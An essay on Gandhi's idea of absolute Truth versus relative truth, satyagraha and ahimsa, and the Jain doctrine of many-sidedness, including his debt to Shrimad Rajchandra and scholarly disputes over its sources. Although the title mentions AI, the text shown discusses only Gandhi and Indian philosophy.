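# Gandhi on absolute Truth, relative truths and the public admission of error, and what they suggest for AI

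## What Gandhi meant by absolute Truth and relative truth

Mohandas Karamchand Gandhi (1869–1948) led the mass nonviolent campaigns against British rule in India. He grew up in Gujarat, in western India, trained as a lawyer in London, and spent about twenty years in South Africa, where he organised the Indian minority against discriminatory laws. He returned to India in 1915 and within about five years was the dominant figure in the independence movement. India became independent in August 1947, and a Hindu nationalist shot him dead less than six months later. Admirers called him Mahatma, "great soul", a title he said had often pained him. Louis Fischer, in *The Life of Mahatma Gandhi*, reports his remark that people took him for a saint trying to be a politician, when he was really a politician trying to be a saint.

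Gandhi's politics rested on his belief that there is one absolute Truth, which he identified with God, and that no living person possesses it. He held that each person has only relative truth, the truth as that person conceives it at a particular time, and must act on it until they find something better. Anyone who lives this way will sometimes act wrongly. Gandhi thought people should confess such errors publicly, and from 1919 onwards he made several confessions to the whole country.

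### Satyagraha and ahimsa

The name of Gandhi's method, satyagraha, contains the word for truth. In the Transvaal, where a 1907 law forced Indians to register with the authorities, he at first called the movement "passive resistance". *Gandhi explains 'satyagraha'*, an extract from his 1928 history of the struggle, describes how the newspaper *Indian Opinion* offered a small prize for a better name. Maganlal Gandhi, a relative and co-worker, proposed *sadagraha*, "firmness in a good cause". Gandhi liked it but changed it to satyagraha, from *satya* (truth) and *agraha* (firmness), which literally means holding firmly to truth. A person who practises it is called a satyagrahi.

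The English phrase "passive resistance" had misled even Gandhi's friends. At a meeting in Germiston, near Johannesburg, a sympathetic businessman named Hosken told a white audience that the Indians had taken up the weapon of the weak because they were few in number and had no vote and no arms. Gandhi dropped his planned speech and contradicted him. He thought English passive resisters avoided force mainly when it would not have worked, and some of the suffragettes did set fire to buildings. A satyagrahi gives up force even where it would succeed, and tries to win the opponent over by accepting suffering himself, usually in jail.

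Gandhi rejected violence even where it would succeed, partly because of the limits of human knowledge. In a definition of March 1921, reprinted in the posthumous collection *Non-Violent Resistance* (Gandhi, 1951), he wrote that satyagraha excludes violence because human beings cannot know absolute Truth and are therefore "not competent to punish". He told the Hunter Committee, the official inquiry into the disturbances of 1919, that what one person takes for truth another may take for error, so a satyagrahi has to wean his opponent from error by patience and sympathy. As the word "error" suggests, he still thought his opponents were wrong, but he thought he might not be entitled to hurt them for it.

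Ahimsa means non-harming or nonviolence; its opposite is himsa. In 1930, Gandhi wrote weekly letters from Yeravda prison to the members of his ashram, the religious community he had founded. One of them, *Ahimsa or Love*, defines the word broadly. He writes that not hurting living things is only its "least expression", and that people also violate it by lying, hating, acting with undue haste and keeping what the world needs. Nobody can practise it fully, because even a person standing still harms the micro-organisms under his feet.

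In the same letter Gandhi used a story to connect ahimsa to the limits of knowledge. An ancient seeker, knowing that nobody in a mortal body can see Truth face to face, wondered whether to bear with the people who obstructed him or destroy them. He found that destroying them brought him no progress, because the Truth he sought lay within him and fighting outward enemies made him neglect the enemy within. Gandhi concluded that Truth is the end and ahimsa the means, and that a means must be within reach. A person who cannot have the whole Truth can still refrain from harm, which is why Gandhi ranked ahimsa as the supreme duty.

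### The introduction to the Autobiography

Gandhi's fullest statement of the distinction between absolute Truth and relative truth opens *The Story of My Experiments with Truth*, the autobiography he wrote in weekly instalments for his Gujarati paper *Navajivan*. The *Introduction* (Gandhi, 1925), signed on 26 November 1925, begins with an objection from a God-fearing friend, who asked what would happen if Gandhi rejected tomorrow the principles he held today. The friend worried that people who shaped their conduct on the authority of his word might be misled, and asked whether it would be better to write nothing, at least for now.

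Gandhi granted that the argument had some effect on him, but he replied that he did not mean to write a real autobiography, only an account of experiments. He claimed no more for the results of these experiments than a scientist does, who works with the utmost care and still "never claims any finality about his conclusions". He wrote that he had searched himself through and through and was still far from claiming infallibility.

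Gandhi then called truth the "sovereign principle", which contains the other principles of conduct, including nonviolence and celibacy. He used the word for several things that English usually keeps separate: truthfulness in speech, truthfulness in thought, "the relative truth of our conception", and the absolute Truth, which is eternal and is God. This makes it easy to confuse honesty with correctness, but a person can be completely truthful in speech and thought and still hold a false belief.

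Gandhi said that he had not yet found God and had caught only faint glimpses of Him. Until he found Him, he had to hold to the relative truth as he had conceived it, and that truth had to be his "beacon", his "shield and buckler".

Gandhi also sounds much more confident in the same text. After disclaiming finality, he wrote that to him his conclusions "appear to be absolutely correct, and seem for the time being to be final". If they did not, he said, he would base no action on them. As long as his acts satisfied his reason and his heart, he had to hold firmly to his original conclusions.

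Some of the tension is only apparent. To believe something is to take it as true, but a person can believe each thing he says and still expect that some of it is mistaken, without knowing which part. Philosophers call this the paradox of the preface, after the author who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for the errors that surely remain. Gandhi does the same in his introduction. He is confident in each conclusion while he acts on it, but modest about his conclusions as a whole over time.

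The comparison with science fits Gandhi's willingness to revise his conclusions, but it fits poorly with the level of conviction he demanded before acting. A scientist can run an experiment, or a doctor can start a treatment, because a hypothesis seems likely, even if it is far from certain. Gandhi wrote that he would not act at all on a conclusion that did not seem to him final for the time being. Whether readers see his willingness to revise or his conviction as more central has a good deal to do with how they explain his modesty.

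Gandhi answers the friend's worry about followers near the end. He hoped that no one would regard his advice as authoritative. He offered his experiments as illustrations, and said each reader should carry out his own "according to his own inclination and capacity". He also promised not to conceal or understate anything ugly. This position is attractive for an author but harder for the commander of a movement to hold. In October 1938 he published a list of conditions for a successful campaign, which is among the extracts in the anthology chapter *Satyagraha*. One condition is that satyagrahis obey their commander from the heart, with "no mental reservation". A volunteer who had joined the march was therefore less free to reject Gandhi's conclusions than a reader of the Autobiography was.

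### Four claims that people run together

Gandhi's belief in one Truth is a claim about reality, and it does not by itself prevent dogmatism, since many people have believed in one Truth and thought their own church or party had all of it. Gandhi added that no one has the whole, but this does not tell anyone how to live. Some of the ancient sceptics doubted that anyone had found the truth and concluded that a wise person suspends judgement. Gandhi held instead that each person must act on what he sees, since he has no other guide.

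The duty to act on what one sees also does not imply that what one sees could be wrong. Someone might think of his own view as incomplete but accurate, like a correct map of one valley. He would expect to add to it but not to correct it. Gandhi claimed separately that a person's view may need correcting, when he compared himself to the scientist who keeps an open mind. He wrote about both incompleteness and error, often without marking which he meant.

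### From "God is Truth" to "Truth is God"

In 1925 Gandhi wrote that he worshipped God as Truth only. Some years later he reversed the terms and said that Truth is God. He explained why at a meeting in Switzerland in 1931. In *Truth Is God*, the text of that speech, he dates the change to two years earlier, about 1929. He had certainly made it by 1930, when he wrote to the ashram from prison that "Truth is God" was the more correct form. That letter opens *From Yeravda Mandir* (Gandhi, 1932).

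One reason was that no one he met, atheists included, denied the necessity or power of truth. He gave the example of the Victorian freethinker Charles Bradlaugh, whom he would have called truth-fearing and therefore God-fearing, though he knew Bradlaugh would have objected. Another reason was that millions had committed atrocities in God's name. He immediately admitted that scientists commit cruelties in the name of truth, and mentioned vivisection, so he did not think a better word would prevent cruelty. He also argued from language that Truth is simply what exists, since *satya* comes from *sat*, "being". In an undated letter, *Truth is God*, he added that the usual Gujarati word for God means "ruler", and that good conduct out of fear of a ruler is hardly good.

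The politics of the 1920s probably played a part. Togawa's *A Tree Has a Single Trunk, But Many Branches and Leaves* follows Gandhi's statements on religion through the Hindu–Muslim riots of that decade and finds that by 1930 he had stopped framing the matter in terms of individual religions. Hindus and Muslims could also share a formula that an atheist could accept.

"God is Truth" assumes that the listener already accepts God, whereas Gandhi's reversal, "Truth is God", makes anyone who honestly pursues truth a worshipper, even if they don't think of it as worship. The reversal doesn't make Truth easier to know. In the Swiss speech, Gandhi still called the human mind "a limited thing" and said God was beyond its grasp.

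### The inner voice and the training it needs

Gandhi told the Swiss audience that truth is "what the voice within tells you." On its own, this definition would make every sincere person an authority, and Gandhi himself raised the difficulty by asking why different people arrive at contrary truths. He explained that human minds work through countless media and have not all developed alike. He concluded that the search for truth requires preparation, much as a laboratory experiment requires a course of scientific instruction.

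Gandhi held that a person must take five vows before beginning the experiment: truth, brahmacharya (purity, and in his own life celibacy), nonviolence, poverty and non-possession. The seeker also had to reduce himself "to a zero". Gandhi said that not everyone could properly claim to hear the voice of conscience, and that a bewildered world was hearing a great deal of untruth because everybody was claiming the right of conscience without any discipline.

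The vows make sense because they remove the usual motives for self-deception. A person with no property to protect and no enemy to hate has less reason to hear what suits him. But the vows test only the person listening, so they can't show whether what he hears is true. Two people could keep all five vows for years and hear opposite things, and Gandhi's only further advice in the speech for that case is humility.

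Sometimes Gandhi wrote as if no test were necessary. In *Truth*, he wrote that every person has an inmost centre where Truth dwells in fullness, and that untruth "cannot be mistaken for Truth". This is hard to reconcile with his admission that sincere people reach contrary conclusions. A charitable reading partly reconciles them, because the sentence is about wrongdoers, who know that they are doing wrong. A man may be sure that he is cheating his neighbour but unsure what India should do about salt. That reading does not explain Gandhi's account of hearing the voice himself. He recalled that it came after a terrific inner struggle and was "unmistakable" and "irresistible", and that he listened and made certain that it was the Voice.

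### Why this is not relativism

Relativism here means the view that each person's truth is final for that person, so that when two people disagree, neither is mistaken. Some of Gandhi's statements sound relativist. He said in Switzerland that what is truth for one may be untruth for another. In the prison letter on Truth, he wrote that there is nothing wrong in every man following Truth according to his lights, and that it is even his duty to do so.

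Gandhi's next remarks rule out a relativist reading. He compares the different truths that honest people reach to the countless and apparently different leaves of one tree. If someone who follows the truth as he sees it makes a mistake, Gandhi says, "it will be automatically set right", because a person who takes the wrong path stumbles and so finds his way back. If each person's truth were final for that person, no one could stumble in this way, and no one would have a reason to take five vows before trusting their own conscience.

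It is less clear how the correction is supposed to work. Gandhi relied on *tapas*, or self-suffering. He held that the search for Truth requires the seeker to suffer, sometimes to die, and leaves no room for self-interest, so nobody who searches selflessly can lose his bearings for long. Suffering may well drive out people who seek gain, but it is a poor way to choose between sincere people who disagree. Gandhi's examples in that letter include the Hindu king Harishchandra, the imams Hasan and Husain, and the Christian saints, who suffered for creeds that contradict one another on important points. He would have called these creeds leaves of the same tree, but this assumes that their differences are only apparent. Where two beliefs really do conflict, the believers' suffering cannot settle which is right.

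Gandhi's conduct in a dispute best shows how far he was from relativism. In 1925 satyagrahis at Vykom, in the princely state of Travancore, were trying to open the roads around a temple to the castes whom orthodox Hindus treated as "unapproachable". In a passage reprinted in the chapter *Satyagraha*, Gandhi told them to think of things as their opponents did. He wrote that most of the world's misunderstandings would vanish if people did this, and that the satyagrahis should believe that the orthodox meant what they said. He did not suggest that the orthodox might have a truth of their own about the roads. He thought they were wrong and that the satyagrahis should show them this by suffering, since appeals to reason do little against very old prejudices backed by religious authority.

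### Three ways to read him

Gandhi was sure of his ground at Vykom, yet he denied that he possessed the Truth, and there are at least three ways to explain this. The Jain reading starts from many-sidedness (*anekantavada*), the Jain doctrine that reality has many aspects and that an ordinary statement captures only some of them. Gandhi himself used this idea in 1926, with the fable of the blind men and the elephant. On this reading, he is modest because his vision is partial. He sees something real, and others see something real that he misses. The fallibilist reading is that he is modest because any belief, however well supported, might be wrong. The 1921 definition, which says that a person cannot know the Truth and so may not punish, fits this reading most naturally. The conviction reading is that he meant it when he called his conclusions "absolutely correct". On this reading, he had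 no doubt about his moral judgements, and he refused to force or condemn others out of moral restraint, which a person can practise while being certain.

The readings also differ on whether Gandhi, when he announced that he had blundered, had given up a belief or only a tactic, a date or an estimate of how ready his followers were. His own remarks support both views. In a note to his readers at the front of the compilation *The Essence of Hinduism* (Gandhi, 1987), he said that he did not care about appearing consistent and had discarded many ideas in his search after Truth. In 1939, after more than thirty years of satyagraha, he wrote that he had no set theory of it and was "still groping". Yet in the introduction of 1925 he wrote that even his "Himalayan blunders", the name he had given to his error of 1919, seemed trifling to him because he had kept strictly to the path, which suggests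 that he saw mistakes in his individual steps but not in his direction.

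## The Jain reading: many-sided reality and the debt to Shrimad Rajchandra

Jainism is an ancient Indian religion that treats non-harming as the highest duty, and Gandhi's native Gujarat has long had an influential community of Jain merchants. Shrimad Rajchandra, the religious adviser Gandhi trusted most as a young man, was a Jain. In January 1926 Gandhi wrote that he did not mind being an *anekantavadi*, a believer in many-sidedness. He may have learned his modesty about truth partly from Rajchandra, but this is an inference, and what Gandhi professed in 1926 differs from what Jain philosophers taught.

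### One thing, many aspects

Many-sidedness is primarily a claim about things, and secondarily about people's opinions of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023) traces it to the wandering teachers of about the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, who answered philosophical questions by separating their possible meanings. One of them was Mahavira, the last of the great Jain teachers. In one scripture, a disciple asks the monk Jamali whether the world is eternal, and Jamali is too confused to reply. Mahavira answers that the world and the soul are each both eternal and non-eternal. The soul is eternal because it never stops existing, and non-eternal because it becomes an animal, then a man, then a god.

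Mahavira does not contradict himself here, because he says in what sense each half of his answer is true. The soul is permanent as a substance, but its states, which Jain philosophers call modes, keep changing. Later Jains applied this to everything that exists. An early systematic work, the *Treatise on What There Is*, defines existence as "endowed with production, decay and duration".

Indian philosophers debated whether a thing exists before it is made, using the example of a potter. If the pot already exists, the potter seems to have nothing left to do, and if it doesn't, he seems to make something out of nothing. The Jain answer is that the pot already exists as clay but not yet as a thing with that shape and use. Jains gave the clay and the shape equal standing and held that the two form a single thing. They were also realists, who thought that the world exists independently of what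 anyone knows about it. On their view, different descriptions of a pot can be true because the pot itself has several aspects.

### Standpoints

Nobody can attend to every aspect of a thing at once. A standpoint (*naya*) is a way of attending to some aspects and setting the others aside for the moment. The usual Jain list has seven standpoints. Four concern things: a person may consider both what things share and how they differ, though not in the same moment; only what they share, as when we call a pot, a brick and a tile "clay"; the differences that matter in daily life; or only what is present now. The other three concern words: their grammar, their etymology, and whether a thing is now doing what the etymology of its name implies.

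A person can learn something true from any of these standpoints, but he goes wrong when he takes what he sees from one of them for the whole and denies the rest. Jain philosophers classified their rivals by the standpoint each had mistaken for the whole. They thought the followers of Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school which teaches that only one permanent reality ultimately exists, were right about the unity of things but wrong to deny their differences. They thought the Buddhists were right about impermanence but wrong to deny that anything lasts. Pujyapada, a Jain writer of the sixth century, compared the standpoints to threads, which are useful only once woven into cloth. The Jains believed that their own philosophy combined the standpoints in this way.

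### Seven things to say about a pot

Conditional assertion (*syadvada*) is the Jain rule of putting the word *syat* before statements about many-sided things. In ordinary Sanskrit *syat* can mean "perhaps", but Jain logicians used it to mean "in some respect" and combined it with *eva*, "certainly", as in "In some respect, the pot certainly exists." The speaker limits the scope of his claim without becoming less confident in it, so *syat* is not a probability estimate like "a 60% chance of rain".

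Suppose a red clay pot is in a kitchen. It exists with respect to its own substance, place, time and state, but not with respect to those of other things, since it is not wooden, on the terrace or blue. The sixth-century philosopher Samantabhadra thought that nobody could reasonably object to this. Not being blue is part of being this red pot, and a thing to which no "is not" applied would have no definite nature.

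A speaker can say first that the pot is and then that it is not, but language has no word for saying both at once. Jain logicians therefore called the pot, considered in this way, "inexpressible". They treated "inexpressible" as a third basic predicate rather than a compound of "is" and "is not". *Explanation of the Seven Predicates*, a chapter by Matilal, Shah and Malvania (1981), suggests that they thought the affirmation and the denial were so perfectly balanced that they merged into a single unit.

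With three basic predicates, the rest is arithmetic. Let *x* stand for "is", *y* for "is not" and *z* for "inexpressible". A statement can include or leave out each of the three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. One of the eight leaves out all three and so says nothing about the pot. The other seven are the Jain forms of assertion, in the order that Matilal, Shah and Malvania (1981), in *Central Philosophy of Jainism Anekanta Vada*, give them:

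| In some respect, the pot … | Predicates combined |
|---|---|
| exists | *x* |
| does not exist | *y* |
| exists and (in another respect) does not exist | *xy* |
| is inexpressible | *z* |
| exists and is inexpressible | *xz* |
| does not exist and is inexpressible | *yz* |
| exists, does not exist and is inexpressible | *xyz* |

There are three ways to use one predicate, three ways to use two and one way to use all three. Order makes no difference, so *yx* is the same form as *xy*.

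The count depends on treating "inexpressible" as basic. A critic who treats it as only "is" joined to "is not" will be left with three forms: *x*, *y* and *xy*. Koller's *Lessons of Ahimsā and Anekānta for Contemporary Life* explains that affirming and denying one after the other is enough to describe change, as when a thing arises and later decays. Jains wanted "inexpressible" for cases where two descriptions seem to exclude each other at the same moment, but a person with a wider view would see that they are complementary.

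Gandhi used none of this technical apparatus, but "in some respect, certainly" would help explain how he regarded his own conclusions. Someone who is sure of what he sees, and equally sure that there is more to see, can call his conclusions correct without calling them final, as Gandhi did in the Autobiography.

### Who sees the whole

Jains believe that some people have known every aspect of everything. They think of the soul as naturally unobstructed consciousness, and of karma as a fine kind of matter that sticks to the soul because of its passions and blocks its knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to looking in a red mirror and seeing a red face. A person who gives up attachment and stops doing harm gradually clears the karma away, and someone who has removed all the karma that obstructs knowledge is omniscient. Mahavira was the latest omniscient teacher.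 According to traditional Jain cosmology, the present age is too unstable for anyone else in our part of the universe to achieve what he did.

Gandhi and an orthodox Jain would therefore agree that nobody alive has the whole truth. They would disagree about Mahavira, who on the Jain account became omniscient while he still had a body and then taught for a long time. The Jain has the whole truth second-hand, in the scriptures, while Gandhi believed no human had ever had complete knowledge to pass on.

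The idea that a person must purify himself morally to gain knowledge is closer to Gandhi's view, since he required five vows of anyone who wanted to trust the inner voice. But the idea isn't distinctively Jain. In a 1915 letter, soon after returning to India, Gandhi listed truth, celibacy, ahimsa, not stealing and non-possession as the five *yamas*, the restraints of classical yoga. Many Indian schools of thought taught some version of them.

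### Rajchandra and the meeting in Bombay

Gandhi met Rajchandra in 1891, when he landed in Bombay as a newly qualified barrister and learned that his mother had died while he was away. He describes the meeting in a chapter of the Autobiography titled *Raychandbhai*, an affectionate form of Rajchandra's name. Gandhi was staying with Dr Mehta, a friend from his time in London. Rajchandra had married into Mehta's family and was a partner in its jewellery firm. He was in his early twenties, a little older than Gandhi, and already known as a poet. His father was a Vaishnava, a Hindu devoted to Vishnu, and his mother was a Jain.

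Rajchandra was also famous for feats of memory. Gandhi tested him by reading out all the words he knew in several European languages, and Rajchandra repeated them in order. Gandhi envied the gift but was more impressed by Rajchandra's knowledge of the scriptures, his character and his "burning passion for self-realization". Rajchandra kept a religious book and a diary on his business table, and would open one of them as soon as he finished discussing a large deal in pearls or diamonds. Gandhi wrote that no other religious teacher had ever made such an impression on him, and that in moments of spiritual crisis Rajchandra was his "refuge".

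The friendship lasted ten years, mostly by post, until Rajchandra died in 1901 at 33. *Three Letters*, a chapter from an admiring account of the two men, reports that only three letters from their large correspondence survive.

### The twenty-seven questions

The most important letter dates from 1894. Gandhi was in Durban, South Africa, where Christian acquaintances were giving him books, and he was unsure whether his own religion could give him what he needed. He wrote to everyone in India whose judgement he trusted, above all Rajchandra. He sent Rajchandra 27 numbered questions, or 35 counting the secondary ones. Rajchandra's reply is dated 20 October.

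Gandhi asked what the soul is, whether God created the universe, and whether a man can be reborn as a stone. He asked who wrote the Bhagavad Gita and the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. He also asked whether there is any merit in animal sacrifice and whether Jesus was the son of God. Last, he asked whether he should kill a snake that was about to bite him if he had no other way to save himself. In *Shrimad Rajchandra's Reply to Gandhiji's Questions*, Rajchandra hesitated to tell anyone to let himself be bitten, but said that the best course for a person who seeks his spiritual good is to let the body perish.

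Gandhi asked Rajchandra whether one may demand proof from someone who claims that a particular religion is the best. Rajchandra said yes, because people would otherwise have to accept every such claim, and "Only the test of proof can show what is the best". He held that the best religion is the one that does most to free the soul from worldly life. He did not think this was Christianity, because Christians taught that the soul remains subject to God for ever, even after its liberation, and in his view they gave no true account of karma. He said that he was not writing "in a sectarian spirit".

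Gandhi also asked whether all Indian religions came from the Vedas. Rajchandra thought this impossible. He wrote that the Tirthankaras, the great teachers of the Jains, had revealed knowledge "of a thousand times deeper import than what the Vedas contain". He then said that the ideas in the Vedas and in Jain doctrine have both existed from the beginning of time and only their outward forms have changed, so he saw no room for controversy. Yet in the next sentence he wrote that he and Gandhi should consider which of these systems has more truth in it.

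Rajchandra's answer about the Buddha bears most directly on partial knowledge. He had told Gandhi that the Buddha did not attain *moksha*, the soul's final liberation, and Gandhi asked why. Rajchandra replied that the teachings in the Buddhist scriptures are inconsistent, "and that is not a mark of perfect illumination". He admitted that neither he nor Gandhi had any independent way to find out what the Buddha really thought. He was willing to reconsider if someone could prove that the Buddha's views differed from those in the scriptures.

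Rajchandra was open to argument, courteous to other religions, and willing to admit the limits of his evidence. But he judged other religions against the perfect knowledge he believed the Jain teachers had possessed, and he never suggested that the Christian, the Buddhist and the Jain were each right from their own point of view. He does not use the words *anekantavada* or *syadvada* in the 27 answers.

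### What Gandhi said he owed

*Gandhi & Jainism* quotes a 1926 preface about Rajchandra in which Gandhi recalled that their correspondence had given him "peace of mind" and assured him that Hinduism could give him what he needed. This reassurance is odd, since Rajchandra's letter had ranked the Jain teachers a thousand times above the Vedas. Perhaps it mattered more to Gandhi that an Indian he admired could answer the Christians' questions at all.

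Gandhi admired Rajchandra but would not call him his guru. In *Raychandbhai* he explains that an imperfect teacher is acceptable in worldly matters, but that in spiritual matters only a person of perfect knowledge deserves the title. He wrote that the throne "has remained vacant and my search still continues". *Gandhi And Jainism* (Jain, 2017) lists the qualities that Gandhi required in a guru, including infallibility. Because Gandhi believed that everyone sees only part of the truth, he was unlikely to find such a teacher.

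Gandhi praised Rajchandra for his self-control, his detachment and his habit of writing only what he had experienced himself. None of these tributes mentions many-sidedness. *Gandhi And Jainism* adds that Rajchandra's influence "did not fall on virgin soil", because Gandhi already admired these qualities.

Gandhi discussed many-sidedness by name in his weekly paper *Young India* on 21 January 1926, in a passage reprinted in a collection of his remarks on *Life and God*. He begins by calling himself an Advaitist, a believer in one undivided reality, who can nevertheless support dualism. He has no objection to calling the world both real and unreal, and so doesn't mind being called an *anekantavadi* or a *syadvadi*. But he says his syadvada is "peculiarly my own", not that of the learned, and that he cannot debate with them.

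Gandhi says that in his experience he is always true from his own point of view and often wrong from that of his honest critics, and he knows that "we are both right from our respective points of view". This keeps him from attributing bad motives to people who disagree with him. He gives the example of seven blind men who each touched an elephant and described it differently. Each was right from his own point of view and wrong from that of the others, and "the man who knew the elephant" could see that they were all both right and wrong. Gandhi says this doctrine taught him to judge a Muslim from the Muslim's standpoint and a Christian from the Christian's. He used to resent his opponents' ignorance, but could now love them.

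This passage on many-sidedness does not mention Rajchandra, and these tributes to him do not link him to the idea. Later writers have inferred the connection. *Gandhis Teachers Rajchandra Ravjibhai Mehta* notes that Gandhi's own writings and speeches are the main source for Rajchandra's influence on him, so evidence for the link is hard to find elsewhere.

The inference is still reasonable. Gandhi was close friends with Rajchandra, a Jain, for ten years, and they talked about religion whenever they met. Gandhi may also have learned about many-sidedness from books. *Gandhis Teachers Rajchandra Ravjibhai Mehta* (Sharma, 2005) includes in Gandhi's reading the *Shaddarshana Samuchchaya*, a survey of the Indian schools of philosophy by the Jain monk Haribhadra, one of the doctrine's main exponents. Rajchandra cites the same work in his answer about God and creation. But the books Rajchandra sent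 Gandhi also included part of the *Yoga Vasishtha*, a Hindu text, so even this friendship did not give him a purely Jain education.

Gandhi seems to have had little taste for the technical side of Jain thought. In a letter of 1932, which *Gandhi & Jainism* also quotes, he wrote that Jainism had stated the truth "logically and unpoetically and, therefore, coldly", whereas ordinary people crave poetry. He was probably being accurate when he said that his syadvada was his own. A Jain logician who says that the pot exists "in some respect" can name the respect, and anyone can check whether the pot is made of clay. In Gandhi's version the points of view are those of people, and it is much harder to say in what respect one of his critics is right.

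### Advaita, Tolstoy and the devotional poets

Advaita Vedanta is at least as likely a source for the distinction between absolute and relative truth. Its followers distinguish two levels of reality. At the highest level, only Brahman, the one undivided reality, exists. At the everyday level, pots, people and duties are real enough to live by, until a person knows Brahman and sees that they were never ultimately real. In the same way, a man who mistakes a coiled rope for a snake sees that there was no snake when he looks more closely.

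In the Jain view, a partial truth remains true alongside others, while in Advaita a lower truth gives way to a higher one. Gandhi sounds closer to Advaita when he resolves to hold to relative truth until he reaches the absolute, but closer to Jain many-sidedness when he uses the images of the elephant and of the many leaves on one tree.

The *Young India* passage mixes Jain and Vedantic ideas. Gandhi writes that the world "is changing every moment, and is therefore unreal", but that it is real to the extent that something in it persists. A Jain philosopher would have rejected the inference from change to unreality, because Jains hold that change is as much a part of existence as permanence is. Gandhi took the label from the Jains, but his argument for accepting it starts from a Vedantic premise.

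Hazama (2022), in *Unravelling the Myth of Gandhian Non-violence*, challenges the idea of a Jain root on different grounds. He searched Gandhi's collected works in Gujarati, Hindi and English for the word *ahimsa*. In the writings from South Africa, where Gandhi lived until 1914, he found ten uses in *Hind Swaraj*, Gandhi's short 1909 book arguing for Indian self-rule, and two more in private letters. All twelve concern diet, the protection of cows or the quarrel between Hindus and Muslims about eating meat. None appears in the chapter of *Hind Swaraj* that explains satyagraha.

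In that chapter Gandhi relied on *daya*, or compassion. He quoted the Hindu poet Tulsidas, who called compassion the root of religion, and Gandhi's own English version translates the word as "love". He also admired devotional poets such as Kabir and Mirabai. He listed twenty works that influenced him, and the first six are by Leo Tolstoy, the Russian novelist who in old age preached non-resistance and a "law of love". Rajchandra had written something similar about compassion in a book that Gandhi read in South Africa, but *Hind Swaraj* mentions neither Rajchandra nor Jainism.

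Hazama dates the change to 1915. In Calcutta that year, Gandhi told students, some of them drawn to revolutionary violence, that assassination was foreign to India and that Hinduism meant abstaining from himsa. Soon afterwards he wrote to his relative Maganlal Gandhi, who had helped to name satyagraha, that he had seen very clearly in Calcutta that ahimsa was its foundation. Hazama thinks Gandhi wanted an Indian and Hindu answer to the revolutionaries at a time when Hindu nationalism was growing. He also needed money for his new ashram from the merchants of Ahmedabad, many of them Jains or Vaishnavas for whom ahimsa was already a central doctrine. Gandhi first used the English word "non-violence" on 18 April 1919, when he suspended his first nationwide campaign.

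Word counts can show when Gandhi began to use a term, but they are weaker evidence of when he first had the idea. He had already rejected violence while in South Africa. Rajchandra had told him in 1894 that killing an animal for sacrifice is always sinful, and had given him the answer about the snake, so he knew a very strict form of ahimsa twenty years before he adopted the word. Hazama accepts that nobody can rule out the influence of Gandhi's childhood, but he shows that Gandhi's later account of his nonviolence as ancient and Indian leaves out how he explained it at the time.

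This also affects how strong the *Young India* passage is as evidence. By 1926 Gandhi had been restating his ideas in Indian religious terms for about ten years. He ends the passage by saying that his many-sidedness is "the result of the twin doctrine of Satya and Ahimsa". If so, he derived it from truth and nonviolence, and may have given it the Jain name only afterwards. But Tolstoy and the poets, at least as Hazama presents them, gave Gandhi a language of love and compassion, not a theory of partial knowledge. Jainism and Vedanta remain more likely sources for the idea that each person sees only a part.

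### Did Jains mean it as tolerance?

Many modern writers treat many-sidedness as ahimsa extended to ideas. I.C. Jain calls it the "Intellectual Ahiṃsā" of the Jains in the essay *Syādvāda an Intellectual Ahimsā*, but notes that the term is modern. The Pluralism Project's *Anekantavada* quotes an American Jain as saying that a Jain who sits down with a Muslim has a duty to listen to his beliefs and learn from him. Gandhi used the idea in much the same way in 1926.

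John Cort, a historian of Jainism, disputes that Jains traditionally meant this. In *"Intellectual ahiṃsā" revisited* (2000), he traces the modern interpretation to the 1930s. Earlier Jains, he argues, used many-sidedness to show that the metaphysics of other schools was only relatively true. They claimed absolute truth for their own, on the grounds that it alone rested on the knowledge of an omniscient teacher. Cort also gives historical examples of Jain intolerance, but he takes seriously the curiosity that Jains showed about other philosophies.

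Other scholars support him on the main point. Soni (1998), in *Manifoldness, Jaina theory of*, accepts that the doctrine can be seen as an attempt at intellectual nonviolence, but adds that Jains defended it as vehemently as others defended their own views. In *Lessons of Ahimsa and Anekanta for Contemporary Life*, Paul Dundas cites a Jain text whose author had no patience with people who are neutral about everything, and wrote that an expert in jewels does not stay neutral between a real gem and a piece of glass. In *Beyond Anekāntavāda*, Dundas thinks that anyone looking for tolerance in the tradition should turn instead to the seventeenth-century monk Yashovijaya, whom Jains associate with the virtue of neutrality. Yashovijaya could praise good qualities in people of other faiths, but he too thought it a mistake to accept every view as true.

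The 1894 letter fits Cort's account well. Rajchandra was generous to other religions, but he ranked them and asked for proof. If Gandhi did learn many-sidedness from him, he probably learned the older version, in which a person examines other views to find out how far they fall short. In 1926 Gandhi gave a more generous version, in which he and his honest critics are both right. That version came a few years before the period in which Cort traces the idea of intellectual ahimsa, and it may have been Gandhi's own.

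### The man who knew the elephant

A well-known objection to the parable of the blind men is that its narrator describes the entire elephant, even though the story is about the limits of what people can know. If he were as blind as the others, he could not know that the trunk and the tail belong to one animal, or that each man is holding a real part of it. So a person who says that every religion has grasped part of the truth seems to claim a better view than any of the believers has. In The Pluralism Project's version, a wise sixth man has this better view and explains to the five blind men that each of them is partly right.

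Potter, in *Encyclopedia of Indian Philosophies*, raises a similar worry about Jain philosophy as a whole. A Jain's thesis is either a claim to truth or one more way of looking at the world. If it is only a way of looking, it is hard to see how a Jain saint could have knowledge. If it is a claim to truth, Potter asks what becomes of the truth that Jains say they find in opposing views.

Jains can accept the first half of the objection. They believe that Mahavira and the omniscient teachers before him saw the whole elephant, and that a Jain who tells the story is passing on what they knew. They can reply to Potter that their thesis is a truth about all the aspects together, and that rival views remain partly true as long as nobody treats one aspect as the whole. This is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already believe in the omniscient teachers. An Advaitist could just as easily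 say that his sages saw the whole elephant and that it has no parts. Some modern admirers of the doctrine would rather not rely on omniscient teachers. The article *Rethinking Anekāntavāda and Animality* (2013) proposes replacing them with practical guides who are themselves incomplete.

Gandhi could not give the traditional Jain answer, since he did not think any human being had ever seen the whole. He placed himself among the blind men. Part of the objection does not apply to him, because a man can discover that his view is partial without seeing everything. A blind man who has been holding the tail and then bumps into a leg knows that his first report left something out. Gandhi said he had often had this experience with his critics. Even without knowing what an elephant looks like, he could also follow the parable's practical advice to look at a dispute from the other side and not assume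 bad motives.

But Gandhi claimed more than this when he wrote that he *knew* he and his critics were both right. From experience, he could have learned at most that his critics had often noticed something he had missed. He believed that all honest people perceive part of the same reality as part of his faith in one Truth, and talking to his critics could not have proved it.

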